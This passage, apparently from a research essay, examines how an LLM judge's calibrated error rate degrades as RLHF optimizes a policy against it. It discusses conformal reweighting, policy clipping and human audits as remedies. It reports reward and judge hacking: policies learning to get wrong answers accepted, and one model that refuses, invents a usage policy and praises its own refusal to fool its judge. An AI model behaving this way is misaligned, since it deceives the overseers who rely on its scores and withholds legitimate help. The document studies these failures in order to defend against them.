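The table applies the bounds to a joint risk of 0.5% and to the developer's 6%. The best-of-n rows assume that each pair contains one selected response and one ordinary response from π_0. The KL rows give the divergence of the whole pair.

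| Change from π_0 | Highest joint risk, starting from 0.5% | Highest joint risk, starting from 6% |
|---|---|---|
| No pair more than twice as probable | 1% | 12% |
| Best of 16 | 7.7% | 63% |
| Best of 64 | 27% | 98% |
| KL divergence of 0.5 nats | 18% | 40% |
| KL divergence of 2 nats | 51% | 85% |

Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats. If the developer knew only that number, they would have to allow for an increase from 0.5% to 48%. If they also knew that the policy is best-of-16, they would only have to allow for an increase from 0.5% to 7.7%.

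A developer could try to prepare for the worst case by calibrating more strictly. *Robust Validation* (2020) does this with prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. To keep joint risk at 5% after best-of-16 sampling, the developer would need a joint risk of about 0.3% on π_0, which allows two accepted errors among 1,000 calibration pairs. To keep it at 5% after any shift of 0.5 nats, they would need a joint risk below one in a million, which is too low to certify with a calibration set of any realistic size.

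### Selective risk can rise faster

Selective risk is joint risk divided by the acceptance rate. If the developer's joint risk stays at 6% while the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 20%, selective risk triples from 10% to 30%.

Selective risk and the escalation rate can get worse at the same time. On π_0, the judge accepts 54% of pairs with a correct verdict and 6% with a wrong one, and escalates the other 40%. If training makes no pair more than twice as probable, accepted errors can still grow to 12% and escalated pairs to 80%, which leaves 8% for correct accepted verdicts. Selective risk is then 12/20, or 60%, up from 10%. If pairs can become about 2.2 times as probable, the correct accepted verdicts can disappear and selective risk can reach 100%.

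Training could plausibly push in this direction if the policy's responses become more alike and most score gaps shrink, while the gaps for badly overrated responses stay above the threshold. A developer who discards the escalated pairs would then train on a small set of verdicts with a high error rate.

### Reward models lose accuracy as the policy moves

Once the divergence reaches log(1/p), which is 5.3 nats for p = 0.5%, the KL bound is no longer informative because it allows every pair to be an accepted error. Real training runs often exceed that divergence, and only experiments can show how close those runs come to the worst case.

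In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual way to study optimization against a reward model. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices, so they could compare the smaller models' scores with the gold model's at any point in training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts, optimizing against the smaller models eventually lowered the gold score, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling.

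*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used this setup to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. With a 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize Reddit posts, accuracy fell toward chance (50%) as the KL divergence grew. The gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the reward model's score kept rising. Smaller reward models became inaccurate faster.

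Some of the lost accuracy could come from closer pairs, which a threshold on the score gap would escalate. Ono and colleagues' other measurement is more worrying. As training went on, the reward model placed a growing share of responses on the wrong side of their group's average score. The training algorithm makes responses above that average more probable and those below it less probable, so a growing share of the updates pushed the policy the wrong way.

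A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to how reliable it stays when a policy is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the choices of gpt-oss-120b to train two kinds of smaller judge, one that reasoned before giving a score and one that did not. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on held-out responses. When policies were trained against the non-reasoning judges, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b.

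Some of that success came from deception. One 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already included a rule against such manipulation. A developer who used gpt-oss-120b for calibration labels would have counted these verdicts as correct.

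### A fixed threshold during training

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the developer's problem. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems, rewarding them with a frozen judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge did not see the reference answer. Before training, Wang set a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it during training.

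| Judge | Size of policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% |

The share rose in all 12 combinations of judge and policy. It started between 16% and 56% and ended between 47% and 99%. The increase was 37% of the largest possible in the best case and 99% in the worst. The policies became little or no more accurate on new problems, and under the weaker judges they became much less accurate. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the training method itself could improve that policy.

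With the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, the judge accepted 57% of answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. By then, at least 73% of the accepted answers were wrong. If a developer had been sending every answer below the threshold to a person, the number sent would have dropped from 43 in 100 to 9, and the judge would have seemed to be getting more reliable to a developer who watched only the labeling bill.

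With the 3B judge, training covered 30% of the distance to the worst case in only about 17 steps of 64 answers each, at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats per answer. With the 7B judge and the larger policy, this took about 45 steps and 13 to 16 nats. Within a model family, larger judges were fooled less, but every judge in the study was fooled to some extent. Wang used no KL penalty, and the models are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

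Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a much better result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their 26-billion-parameter judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and they calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers generated during training, the judge's average probability stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, as high as when they trained it with the answer key.

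This shows that a threshold can hold for the first hundred steps. We can't tell which difference from Wang's experiments mattered, because Agnihotri and Kapoor used a stronger judge, a small KL penalty and a lower learning rate, and they stopped sooner. They also work for the company that built the judge.

The calibration was less reliable on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, while the policy's true accuracy was 17%. The share of wrong answers that the judge called correct stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy was probably not learning to exploit the judge. The gap more likely came from the change in prompts, since the judge had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty. A developer who moves to harder prompts partway through training also violates the density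 ratio formula's assumption that the distribution of prompts stays the same.

### Unfamiliar errors and familiar ones

The threshold might adjust for drift on its own. As the policy moves away from the judge's training data, its responses should look unfamiliar to the judge, so the judge's uncertainty should rise and more pairs should go to people. Drift would then increase the number of human labels needed but cause few errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) takes this view and trains a reward model that gives an interval for each reward, with a wide interval marking an unreliable score. Xu and colleagues found that their uncertainty score was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the reward model's own data, and that the reward model ranked pairs wrongly more often when the score was higher.

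The reply holds exactly for a rule that escalates every pair whose density ratio is above M. Every accepted error would then have a ratio of at most M, so joint risk could grow at most M-fold, however far the policy moved. But the rule would soon escalate too many pairs to be practical, because a divergence of 5 nats corresponds to a typical ratio of about 150. A useful uncertainty score has to distinguish new responses that the judge can still assess from those it cannot.

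Ono and colleagues provide some evidence that a score can do this during training. For each response, they divide the distance between its reward and the group's average reward by the distance between its internal features and the group's average features. A low ratio means a small change to the reward model's final layer would move the response to the other side of the average reward. Responses with higher ratios were more likely to be on the correct side according to the gold model. When training reduced or reversed the weight of fragile responses, those with low ratios, the reward model still judged only about 60% of comparisons correctly, but its accuracy would otherwise have fallen toward 50%.

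Disagreement among several reward models is a less dependable signal. In the same experiments, a method that penalized disagreement among three reward models did worse than no correction on all four summarization tests, but better on both chatbot tests. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement was only weakly related to error. They attributed this partly to the reward models all being fine-tuned from one language model, which makes them likely to share mistakes.

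Training a policy against several judges can lead it to exploit the mistakes they share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against the lowest score from three judges. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its true accuracy did not change. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. None of the fixed thresholds tested could separate these errors from correct answers.

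The wrong answers in Wang's study show why unfamiliarity may be the wrong thing to look for. In one, the policy has to add up the pictures drawn by three people. It correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted this with 82% confidence. Only the last sum is unusual, and π_0 could easily have written the answer, so a novelty score would be unlikely to flag it. Xu and colleagues' threshold escalated a far smaller share of pairs in training than on the benchmark, so the policy's responses evidently scored as more familiar. Their experiment did not measure how often the reward model was wrong about the pairs it kept.

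Underrated responses are even harder to find, because training removes them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that are somewhat too doubtful about a certain kind of correct answer. The trained policy refuses to give such answers at all, even when it knows them. A jury of judges does not help if they share the doubt. The missing answers no longer appear in the comparisons, so neither joint risk nor selective risk includes the loss.

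A judge can catch some hidden errors if it answers the question itself first. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's answer accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a check of 128 problems. The judge was already capable of catching the errors, but its confidence in an answer it was shown did not reflect that capability. This remedy requires a question that the judge can answer independently, so it may work for a tax problem but not for a request for a limerick.

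## Can the guarantee be restored by reweighting the data or restraining the policy?

The developer can compute density ratios exactly, and so can reweight the calibration pairs to resemble the new policy's output. This stops being practical once the new policy is a few nats from π_0, because most pairs then go to people. Alternatively, the developer can keep the new policy close enough to π_0 for the old labels to apply. This lets the judge decide more pairs without people, but it limits how much training can improve the policy.

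### Counting the pairs that have become common

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 calibration pairs contain a long answer, and training makes such pairs four times as probable. The other 900 then become two-thirds as probable. If 20 of the developer's 60 accepted errors are in the long pairs, the joint risk under the new policy is about

(20 × 4 + 40 × 2/3)/1,000 = 10.7%,

up from 6%. The developer can work this out without any new labels, then tighten the threshold until the reweighted risk is acceptable.

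Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each calibration score, and the unknown score of the new pair, the same weight of 1/(n + 1). The weighted version uses the density ratios w and gives calibration pair i the weight

p_i = w_i/(w_1 + … + w_n + w_new).

The new pair gets a weight of w_new divided by the same total. The threshold q is the smallest calibration score for which the weights of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. The method treats the new pair's own score as infinite, so its weight never counts toward 1 − α.

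The proof changes one step of the counting argument for exchangeable pairs. If the n + 1 pairs are exchangeable and we see them all without knowing which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a pair that training has made four times as probable is four times as likely to be the new one as a pair whose probability has not changed. The new score therefore behaves like a random draw from the weighted scores. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant doesn't affect this draw, so the developer only needs the ratios up to a constant factor.

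If the new pair has more than a share α of the total weight, the calibration pairs together have less than 1 − α, so the set contains both responses and the pair goes to a person. With 1,000 calibration pairs whose weights average 1, and α = 5%, this happens whenever w_new is above 53, meaning the pair has become more than 53 times as probable, however confident the judge is.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with a coverage target of 90%. When they resampled the test data to favor certain conditions, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighted intervals that used the exact ratios contained it 90.8% of the time, but their coverage varied more between random splits of the data because a few heavily weighted points had most of the influence.

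### How many labels are left

A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, measures this loss as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (w_1 + … + w_n)²/(w_1² + … + w_n²).

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. In the example with long answers, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones.

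For larger shifts, we can relate this number to the KL divergence. Suppose log w follows a normal distribution with variance s² on pairs from π_0. This is a plausible approximation for long responses, whose log ratio is a sum over many tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time). The weights must average 1, which fixes the mean of log w at −s²/2. The KL divergence is then s²/2, and the average of w² is exp(s²), so

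n_eff ≈ n × exp(−2 × KL).

The table shows this for 1,000 labels. The last column gives the share of new pairs that the judge must escalate at α = 5% because their ratio is above 53.

| KL divergence of the pair | Effective number of labels | New pairs escalated whatever the judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 368 | 0.03% |
| 2 nats | 18 | 16% |
| 5 nats | less than 1 | 63% |
| 10 nats | less than 1 | 91% |

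At 5 nats, half of the new policy's pairs have a ratio above 148, but fewer than one calibration pair in 1,000 does, so the developer has almost no labels on the kind of text that the policy now writes. A pair of 250-token responses reaches 5 nats if the policy has moved by an average of only 0.01 nats per token. One of Wang's policies moved at least 5 nats per answer within about 17 training steps, which is 10 nats or more for a pair.

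The weighted method's guarantee holds under such a shift because the method escalates nearly everything. Capping the largest weights would reduce escalation, but it would also underweight the responses that training has favored most, which are the ones most likely to exploit the judge.

The loss also depends on the form of the shift. If one response in the pair comes from best-of-16 sampling, a shift of 1.84 nats, the normal approximation gives 25 effective labels out of 1,000. The exact figure is 121, because no ratio can exceed 16.

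### When the calibration data affect the policy

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new pair is independent of the calibration pairs. This assumption fails in RLHF because the calibration pairs set the threshold, and the threshold helps determine which verdicts train the policy.

Fannjiang and colleagues' method for feedback covariate shift accounts for this in the weights. It hypothetically swaps each calibration pair with the new pair, then weights the calibration pair according to how probable it would be under the policy that would have resulted. Done exactly, this requires retraining the policy for each of the 1,000 calibration pairs. The developer can avoid most of the problem by keeping calibration pairs out of the policy's training data, so that they affect the policy only through the threshold.

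Repeated rounds make the exact weights harder still. An earlier paper by Prinster and others, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), extends the approach to data from a series of policies, each trained on what came before. The weight of pair i is

p_i = (total probability of all orderings in which pair i comes last)/(total probability of all orderings).

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that exact weights would require retraining the policy for every beginning of every ordering of the pairs. Even ten pairs have 3.6 million orderings, so any practical version has to approximate the weights.

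These weighted methods also assume that the developer has already chosen the policy. If the developer trains ten policies, estimates the risk of each by reweighting, and deploys the most heavily optimized one that looks safe, they will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control to make this choice part of the calibration.

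### Clipping the policy

The method starts with a policy π_0 whose risk is already acceptable and an optimized policy π_t whose risk is unknown. It combines them by capping the density ratio at a number β:

π^(β)(y|x) is proportional to min(π_t(y|x), β × π_0(y|x)).

When β is very small, the cap applies to every response and the result is π_0. When β is very large, the cap applies to none and the result is π_t.

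Suppose a policy can respond to a tax question with a plain answer, a detailed answer, or an answer that cites a ruling that does not exist. Training has made both detailed answers and false citations more common.

| Policy | Plain answer | Detailed answer | False citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| β = 3 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| β = 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
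| π_t | 30% | 30% | 40% |

If the developer can tolerate false citations in 5% of answers, β = 3 is the best choice. It gives more detailed answers than π_t because most of the probability it removes from false citations goes to the other two kinds of answer.

Developers already restrain policies with a KL penalty, but the size of that penalty does not correspond to any particular error rate. Finding a suitable one means trying several values and labelling the output of each. Conformal policy control starts from the tolerated risk α and finds β from labelled responses that π_0 has already written. In the first round, it works like this:

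1. Start with a small β. Give each calibration response the weight w_i = min(π_t/π_0, β).
2. Estimate the risk as (w_1 ℓ_1 + … + w_n ℓ_n + βB)/(w_1 + … + w_n + β), where ℓ_i is the loss on response i and B is the largest possible loss.
3. If the estimate is at most α, increase β and repeat. Stop when it first exceeds α, and use the last β that passed.

The term βB covers the worst case for the next response, in which its weight and loss are both as large as possible. Suppose the 1,000 calibration answers consist of 900 plain ones, 90 detailed ones and 10 false citations. Including the term lowers β from 3 to 2.5, and false citations then make up 4.6% of the restrained policy's answers.

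The worst-case term also limits how far the policy can move from π_0. With 1,000 labels and α = 5%, the restrained policy can make a response at most about 53 times as probable as it was under π_0, even if no calibration response had any loss. Its KL divergence from π_0 is therefore at most log 53, or about 4 nats. Allowing 10 nats would take at least 420,000 labels. The policies in Ono and colleagues' experiments performed best at about 100 nats, far beyond this limit. But a policy can still improve a good deal within 4 nats. Best-of-64 sampling, for example, has a divergence of only about 3.2 nats.

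To sample from the restrained policy, the developer draws a response from π_t, keeps it with probability min(1, β × π_0/π_t), and draws again if they reject it. At β = 3, this keeps every plain answer, 90% of the detailed ones and 7.5% of the false citations, and takes 1.7 draws on average. If π_t has moved so far from π_0 that the developer would reject nearly every draw, they can draw from π_0 instead and keep a response with probability min(1, π_t/(β × π_0)). The average number of draws then equals the largest factor by which the restrained policy raises any response's probability, which is at most about 53 in this case.

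The rejection step uses only the two probabilities, so it works without detecting false citations. For the same reason, it would reject an excellent answer just as often if training had made that answer 40 times as probable.

### What the theorem guarantees

For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the restrained policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

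Here ε bounds the average relative change in β when the developer replaces one calibration response with another. If ε is 1%, α is 5% and B is 1, the limit is 5.95%.

The extra term is needed because the estimated risk can fall and rise again as β increases, so the argument for ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. In the tax example, replacing one of the ten false citations with a plain answer would raise β from 2.5 to 3. Most replacements have a much smaller effect. The average change is about one or two percent, so the theorem limits the risk to 6% or 7%. The true average over calibration sets is almost exactly 5%, because in this example the risk only rises with β.

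The theorem has several conditions:

- The true risk of π_0 must be at most α. If π_0 already cites false rulings in 8% of its answers, no amount of clipping can promise 5%.
- The distribution of prompts must stay the same, and so must the way people judge a given response.
- The developer must be able to compute each response's probability under both policies. For a language model, this has to be the probability under the settings used for sampling.
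- Any response that one policy can produce must be possible under the other. Mixing a small share of π_0 into π_t helps to ensure this.
- The weights must be exact.

The last condition is easy to meet in the first round. If all the calibration responses come from π_0, and the developer did not use them to train π_t, the simple ratios in the procedure are the exact weights. In later rounds, the calibration set includes responses from earlier restrained policies, and the exact weights again involve every ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past responses as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample, which can miss rare responses with larger weights. The theorem does not cover either approximation, so their experiments over many rounds test a close approximation of the method they prove valid.

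### How clipping performed

Two of the main experiments in *Conformal Policy Control* restrain a policy. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data and preferred those whose values it was least sure of. These were often infeasible under a rule that Prinster and colleagues had added to three datasets, including the airfoil data that Tibshirani and colleagues used. Clipping kept the share of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error ended up lower than without clipping, probably because the learner wasted fewer choices on infeasible records.

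The second experiment is closer to RLHF. A language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic test that imitates protein design. After each round, the model trained on comparisons between better and worse sequences. Without clipping, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With clipping, Prinster and colleagues could hold that share to the level they chose, and the sequences still improved. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit. But a developer who wants 5% error among a judge's verdicts needs a far stricter limit, and would probably have to give up more improvement.

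Prinster and colleagues also compared clipping with a standard optimizer that learns to avoid infeasible choices. The optimizer exceeded a 40% limit on violations at all three sampling temperatures tested. Clipping kept violations well below 40% at each temperature, and its results were about as good or better.

Their third main experiment, on medical claims, tests their related method for choosing a threshold when a stricter one can increase the loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and the method removed claims whose confidence was below the threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, including Learn then Test. The experiment can be relevant to judges, but it does not restrain a policy. All the answers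 came from one fixed model, so the results don't show how the method performs when the policy changes.

### A limit for most calibration sets

The 5% is an average over calibration sets, and the rate for a single set can be far from it. In the tax example, a calibration set with 5 false citations instead of 10 gives β = 5.3, and the restrained policy then cites false rulings 8% of the time. About 7% of calibration sets contain 5 or fewer false citations.

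Guo and colleagues aim to keep the risk within the limit α for most calibration sets. They consider a fixed list of settings for the policy, estimate the risk of each, and add a margin to every estimate. To find the margin, they multiply each calibration point's contribution to the estimate by a random number from a normal distribution and record the largest error across all the settings. They repeat this many times and take a high percentile of the recorded errors. A setting passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none passes, they use a policy known to be safe.

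The chance of exceeding the limit provably falls to δ or below as the number of rounds grows without bound, but the proof gives no guarantee for round 5 or round 50. It also assumes that the policies settle around a fixed reference policy and that every action keeps at least some minimum probability. Neither assumption fits a language model in training, because the policy is supposed to keep changing and there are so many possible responses that most must have a probability close to zero.

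Guo and colleagues also propose a better approximation to the many-round weights. They make a table of the probability that each past policy gives to each data point, then rescale the rows and columns until each sums to 1. The last row gives the weights. On a breast-cancer diagnosis task, this method's risk estimates had lower bias and variance than estimates from ordinary density ratios. It kept the rate of missed cancers within its 4% target from the start, while the alternatives needed more data to do so.

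In a repeat of the medical-claims experiment over 1,000 random splits, Prinster and colleagues' threshold method kept more claims but did not reliably meet the target on individual splits. Guo and colleagues' method met the target on the required share of splits and was less cautious than Learn then Test.

Guo and colleagues' test on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, comes closest to a judge that escalates. A small language model proposed an answer, and a separate classifier, or gate, estimated whether it was correct. The system gave the answer only when the gate's estimate was above a threshold. They tested 11 successive versions of the model, with a target of 10% error among the answers given and δ = 20%. Their method had the lowest error of the methods compared and met the target as often as required.

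This was an easier problem than RLHF. The model was learning from correct answers, not from the gate's approval, so training did not push it toward answers that the gate would wrongly approve. Guo and colleagues had also saved all 11 versions in advance and trained a new gate for each one on 2,000 questions. The experiment shows that the method can cope with a changing model, but it did not test a model that was optimizing against the judge.

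### When the threshold changes the data

Thresholds can also influence the data in settings other than RLHF. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, with credit default as its example. Its method starts with a cautious threshold and adjusts it over repeated deployments. The guarantee depends on a limit to how much the data shift for a given change in the threshold.

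Such a limit would be hard to justify for RLHF. Loosening the threshold might add only 1% to the accepted verdicts, but if that 1% includes a type of error that the policy can learn to exploit, the effect of loosening it could be much larger by the end of the round. The developer can avoid needing the limit by keeping the threshold constant for the round and adjusting the policy instead.

### Restraining the pairs that a reward model sees

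Conformal policy control could be applied to a reward model by setting the loss to 1 when the judge accepts a pair and gets it wrong, and to 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the joint risk. This application is an inference from the theorem, and neither Prinster and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues test it.

The developer would choose the judge's threshold on one labelled set and use a second set of 1,000 pairs from π_0 to find β. They would clip the density ratio of the whole pair, so the restrained sampler would draw two responses at a time and accept or reject them together. The judge would compare only accepted pairs. Because these pairs would no longer come directly from π_t, the training algorithm would need to correct for the difference.

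Take the stricter threshold from earlier, which accepted 500 of 1,000 pairs and got 35 wrong, and suppose it does the same on the second set. The joint risk on π_0 is 3.5%, and the developer wants to keep it below 5%. How far the policy can move depends on whether training favors the judge's errors:

| Change in how common the known errors are | Largest increase in any pair's probability |
|---|---|
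| No change | 16-fold |
| 20% more common | 8-fold |
| 40% more common | 1.05-fold |

The last row means the developer would have to stay with π_0 or a policy very close to it, because any policy that makes errors 40% more common must make some pair at least 40% more probable.

Clipping also protects against errors that the calibration set misses. Suppose the judge confidently misjudges a type of pair that makes up one in 10,000 pairs from π_0. A calibration set of 1,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Reweighting a set with none could not reveal the problem, and an unrestrained policy could learn to produce such pairs almost every time. If no pair can become more than 16 times as probable as it was under π_0, pairs of this type can make up at most 0.16% of the restrained policy's pairs.

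A different loss would limit selective risk directly. It is 0 for a correct accepted verdict, 1 for a wrong one and α for an escalated pair. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. Ordinary conformal risk control cannot use this loss because the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. That is not a problem here, because the threshold stays fixed and only the policy changes. With α = 10%, the stricter threshold has an average loss of (35 + 500 × 0.1)/1,000 = 8.5% on π_0, so training can raise the loss by up to 1.5 percentage points without exceeding the limit.

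As with Angelopoulos's correction, the developer has to divide the theorem's extra term by the acceptance rate. If ε is 1% and the judge accepts half the pairs, the limit on selective risk is 11.8% instead of 10%. If it accepts a tenth of them, the limit is 19%. The developer can't work out the new acceptance rate from the old threshold alone, but they can measure it without labels by running the judge on pairs from the restrained policy.

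## Can fresh human labels keep the threshold valid, whatever the policy does?

Clipping keeps the old labels useful by limiting how far the policy can move. The developer can instead train the policy freely and keep buying new labels. This can hold the error rate near a target even while the policy learns to exploit the judge, as long as some of the new labels go to verdicts the judge was confident enough to accept.

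### A threshold that moves after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every case. To apply their method to a judge, let α be the joint risk that the developer will tolerate. The judge keeps a running setting α_t and uses the threshold that would have given a joint risk of α_t on its labelled pairs. When α_t is below zero, it escalates everything. After each pair, err_t is 1 if the judge accepted a verdict that a person disagrees with, and 0 otherwise. The setting then changes to

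α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the setting by 0.009 and any other outcome raises it by 0.001.

The proof is short. The judge makes no errors while α_t is below zero, so the setting never falls below −γ. In the original method, a setting above 1 produces an empty set of answers, which always counts as an error, so the setting never rises above 1 + γ either. Adding up the updates over T pairs gives

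average of err_t − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(Tγ).

Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average error differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

With γ = 0.01, α_1 = 0.1 and 10,000 labelled pairs, this bound is 0.91/100, or about 0.9 percentage points. The error rate can fall below the target by that much, but it can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/100, or 0.11 points. The upper limit does not depend on empty sets, which are of no use to a judge that picks between two responses.

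The argument does not depend on where the pairs come from, so it holds for every sequence of pairs, including one generated by a policy that has learned from all of the judge's earlier verdicts.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock price volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. A fixed setting clearly failed for four of the twelve stocks they examined, including Fannie Mae, whose volatility it missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive setting, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. A larger γ makes the adaptive setting react faster to a shift but also swing more when nothing has changed.

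### What an average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream. A long run of correct verdicts therefore leaves room for a long run of errors later. Suppose the judge is right on the first 900 pairs, which raises α_t from 0.1 to 1. If the policy then finds an error that the judge makes with high confidence, the judge can accept 112 wrong verdicts in a row before α_t falls below zero. The error rate over all 1,012 pairs is 11.1%, which the bound permits, but a policy that updates after every 64 comparisons could train on a batch with no correct verdicts.

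The developer can limit the damage by capping α_t. With a cap of 0.2, the longest possible run of errors is 23, and the upper limit on average error still holds. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) describes later versions, including one by Gibbs and Candès, that bound the error over every shorter stretch of the stream.

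Errors can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. In a round of 20,000 comparisons with a 10% target, the judge could be wrong on all 1,000 comparisons of medical advice and on another 1,000 elsewhere, and still meet the target. The developer can prevent this by running a separate α_t for medical pairs, but the bound is then looser. Over 1,000 pairs, the error rate can exceed the target by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.11.

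The average is also a joint risk, so a judge that escalates most pairs can meet the target even if most of the verdicts it accepts are wrong.

### The labels go to the wrong pairs

The update requires err_t after every pair. For an escalated pair, err_t is 0 by definition, so the developer knows it without a label. For an accepted pair, the developer can learn err_t only by asking a person, which accepting the verdict was supposed to avoid. An ordinary escalation rule collects labels only for escalated pairs, so it doesn't provide the labels the update needs.

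A developer who counted unseen verdicts as correct would raise α_t after every pair, and the judge would soon accept everything. The labels on escalated pairs can't replace the unseen verdicts either, because they come from pairs with narrow score gaps, while training encourages errors on pairs with wide gaps.

The developer can fix this by having people audit a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If the judge accepts 12,000 of 20,000 pairs and the developer sends each accepted pair to a person with probability 2.5%, people will check about 300. Each error they find stands for 1/0.025 = 40 errors, so six errors would give an estimate of 240, or 2% of the accepted verdicts. The estimate is right on average whatever the policy has learned, because the developer picks the pairs at random after the policy has written the responses.

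The table gives the highest error rate consistent with 300 audits, at 95% confidence.

| Errors found in 300 audits | Estimated error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 21 | 7.0% | 9.9% |

The first row comes from solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. When the audits find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free audits. If one accepted verdict in 10,000 is disastrous, 300 audits have only about a 3% chance of finding one.

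The developer can audit some pairs with higher probability than others. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted pairs contain an unusually high-scoring response, and the developer audits 150 of them and 150 of the other 11,000. Each error found in the first group then counts as 6.7 errors, and each one in the second counts as 73. If the audits find 12 errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 80 + 73 = 153 errors, or 1.3%. Dividing 13 by 300 would give 4.3%, which is far too high. Reweighting by policy likelihoods works the same way, but here the developer sets the probabilities and can keep them from becoming tiny. Every accepted pair needs some chance of an audit, because otherwise the estimate would miss its errors.

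When comparisons arrive in large rounds, the developer can audit a round before using it. All 20,000 pairs in a round come from one policy, so a random sample of the accepted ones is a valid test of the rest, however far that policy has moved from π_0. If people check 300 accepted verdicts and find 21 errors or fewer, the developer can update the policy with 95% confidence that the error rate among that round's accepted verdicts is below 10%. The audit adds only 300 pairs to the 8,000 that people already label.

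If the policy updates after every 64 comparisons, the developer has no time for 300 audits between updates, but can feed the audits into adaptive conformal inference, replacing err_t with 1/0.025 = 40 when an audit finds an error and with 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.01, one error found would lower α_t by 0.4 and send the next few hundred pairs to people. At γ = 0.001, it would lower α_t by only 0.04. By the earlier argument, the estimated joint risk over 20,000 pairs then exceeds the target by at most (0.1 + 0.04)/20, or 0.7 percentage points. The true risk differs from the estimate by sampling error, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points if the judge makes 2,000 errors.

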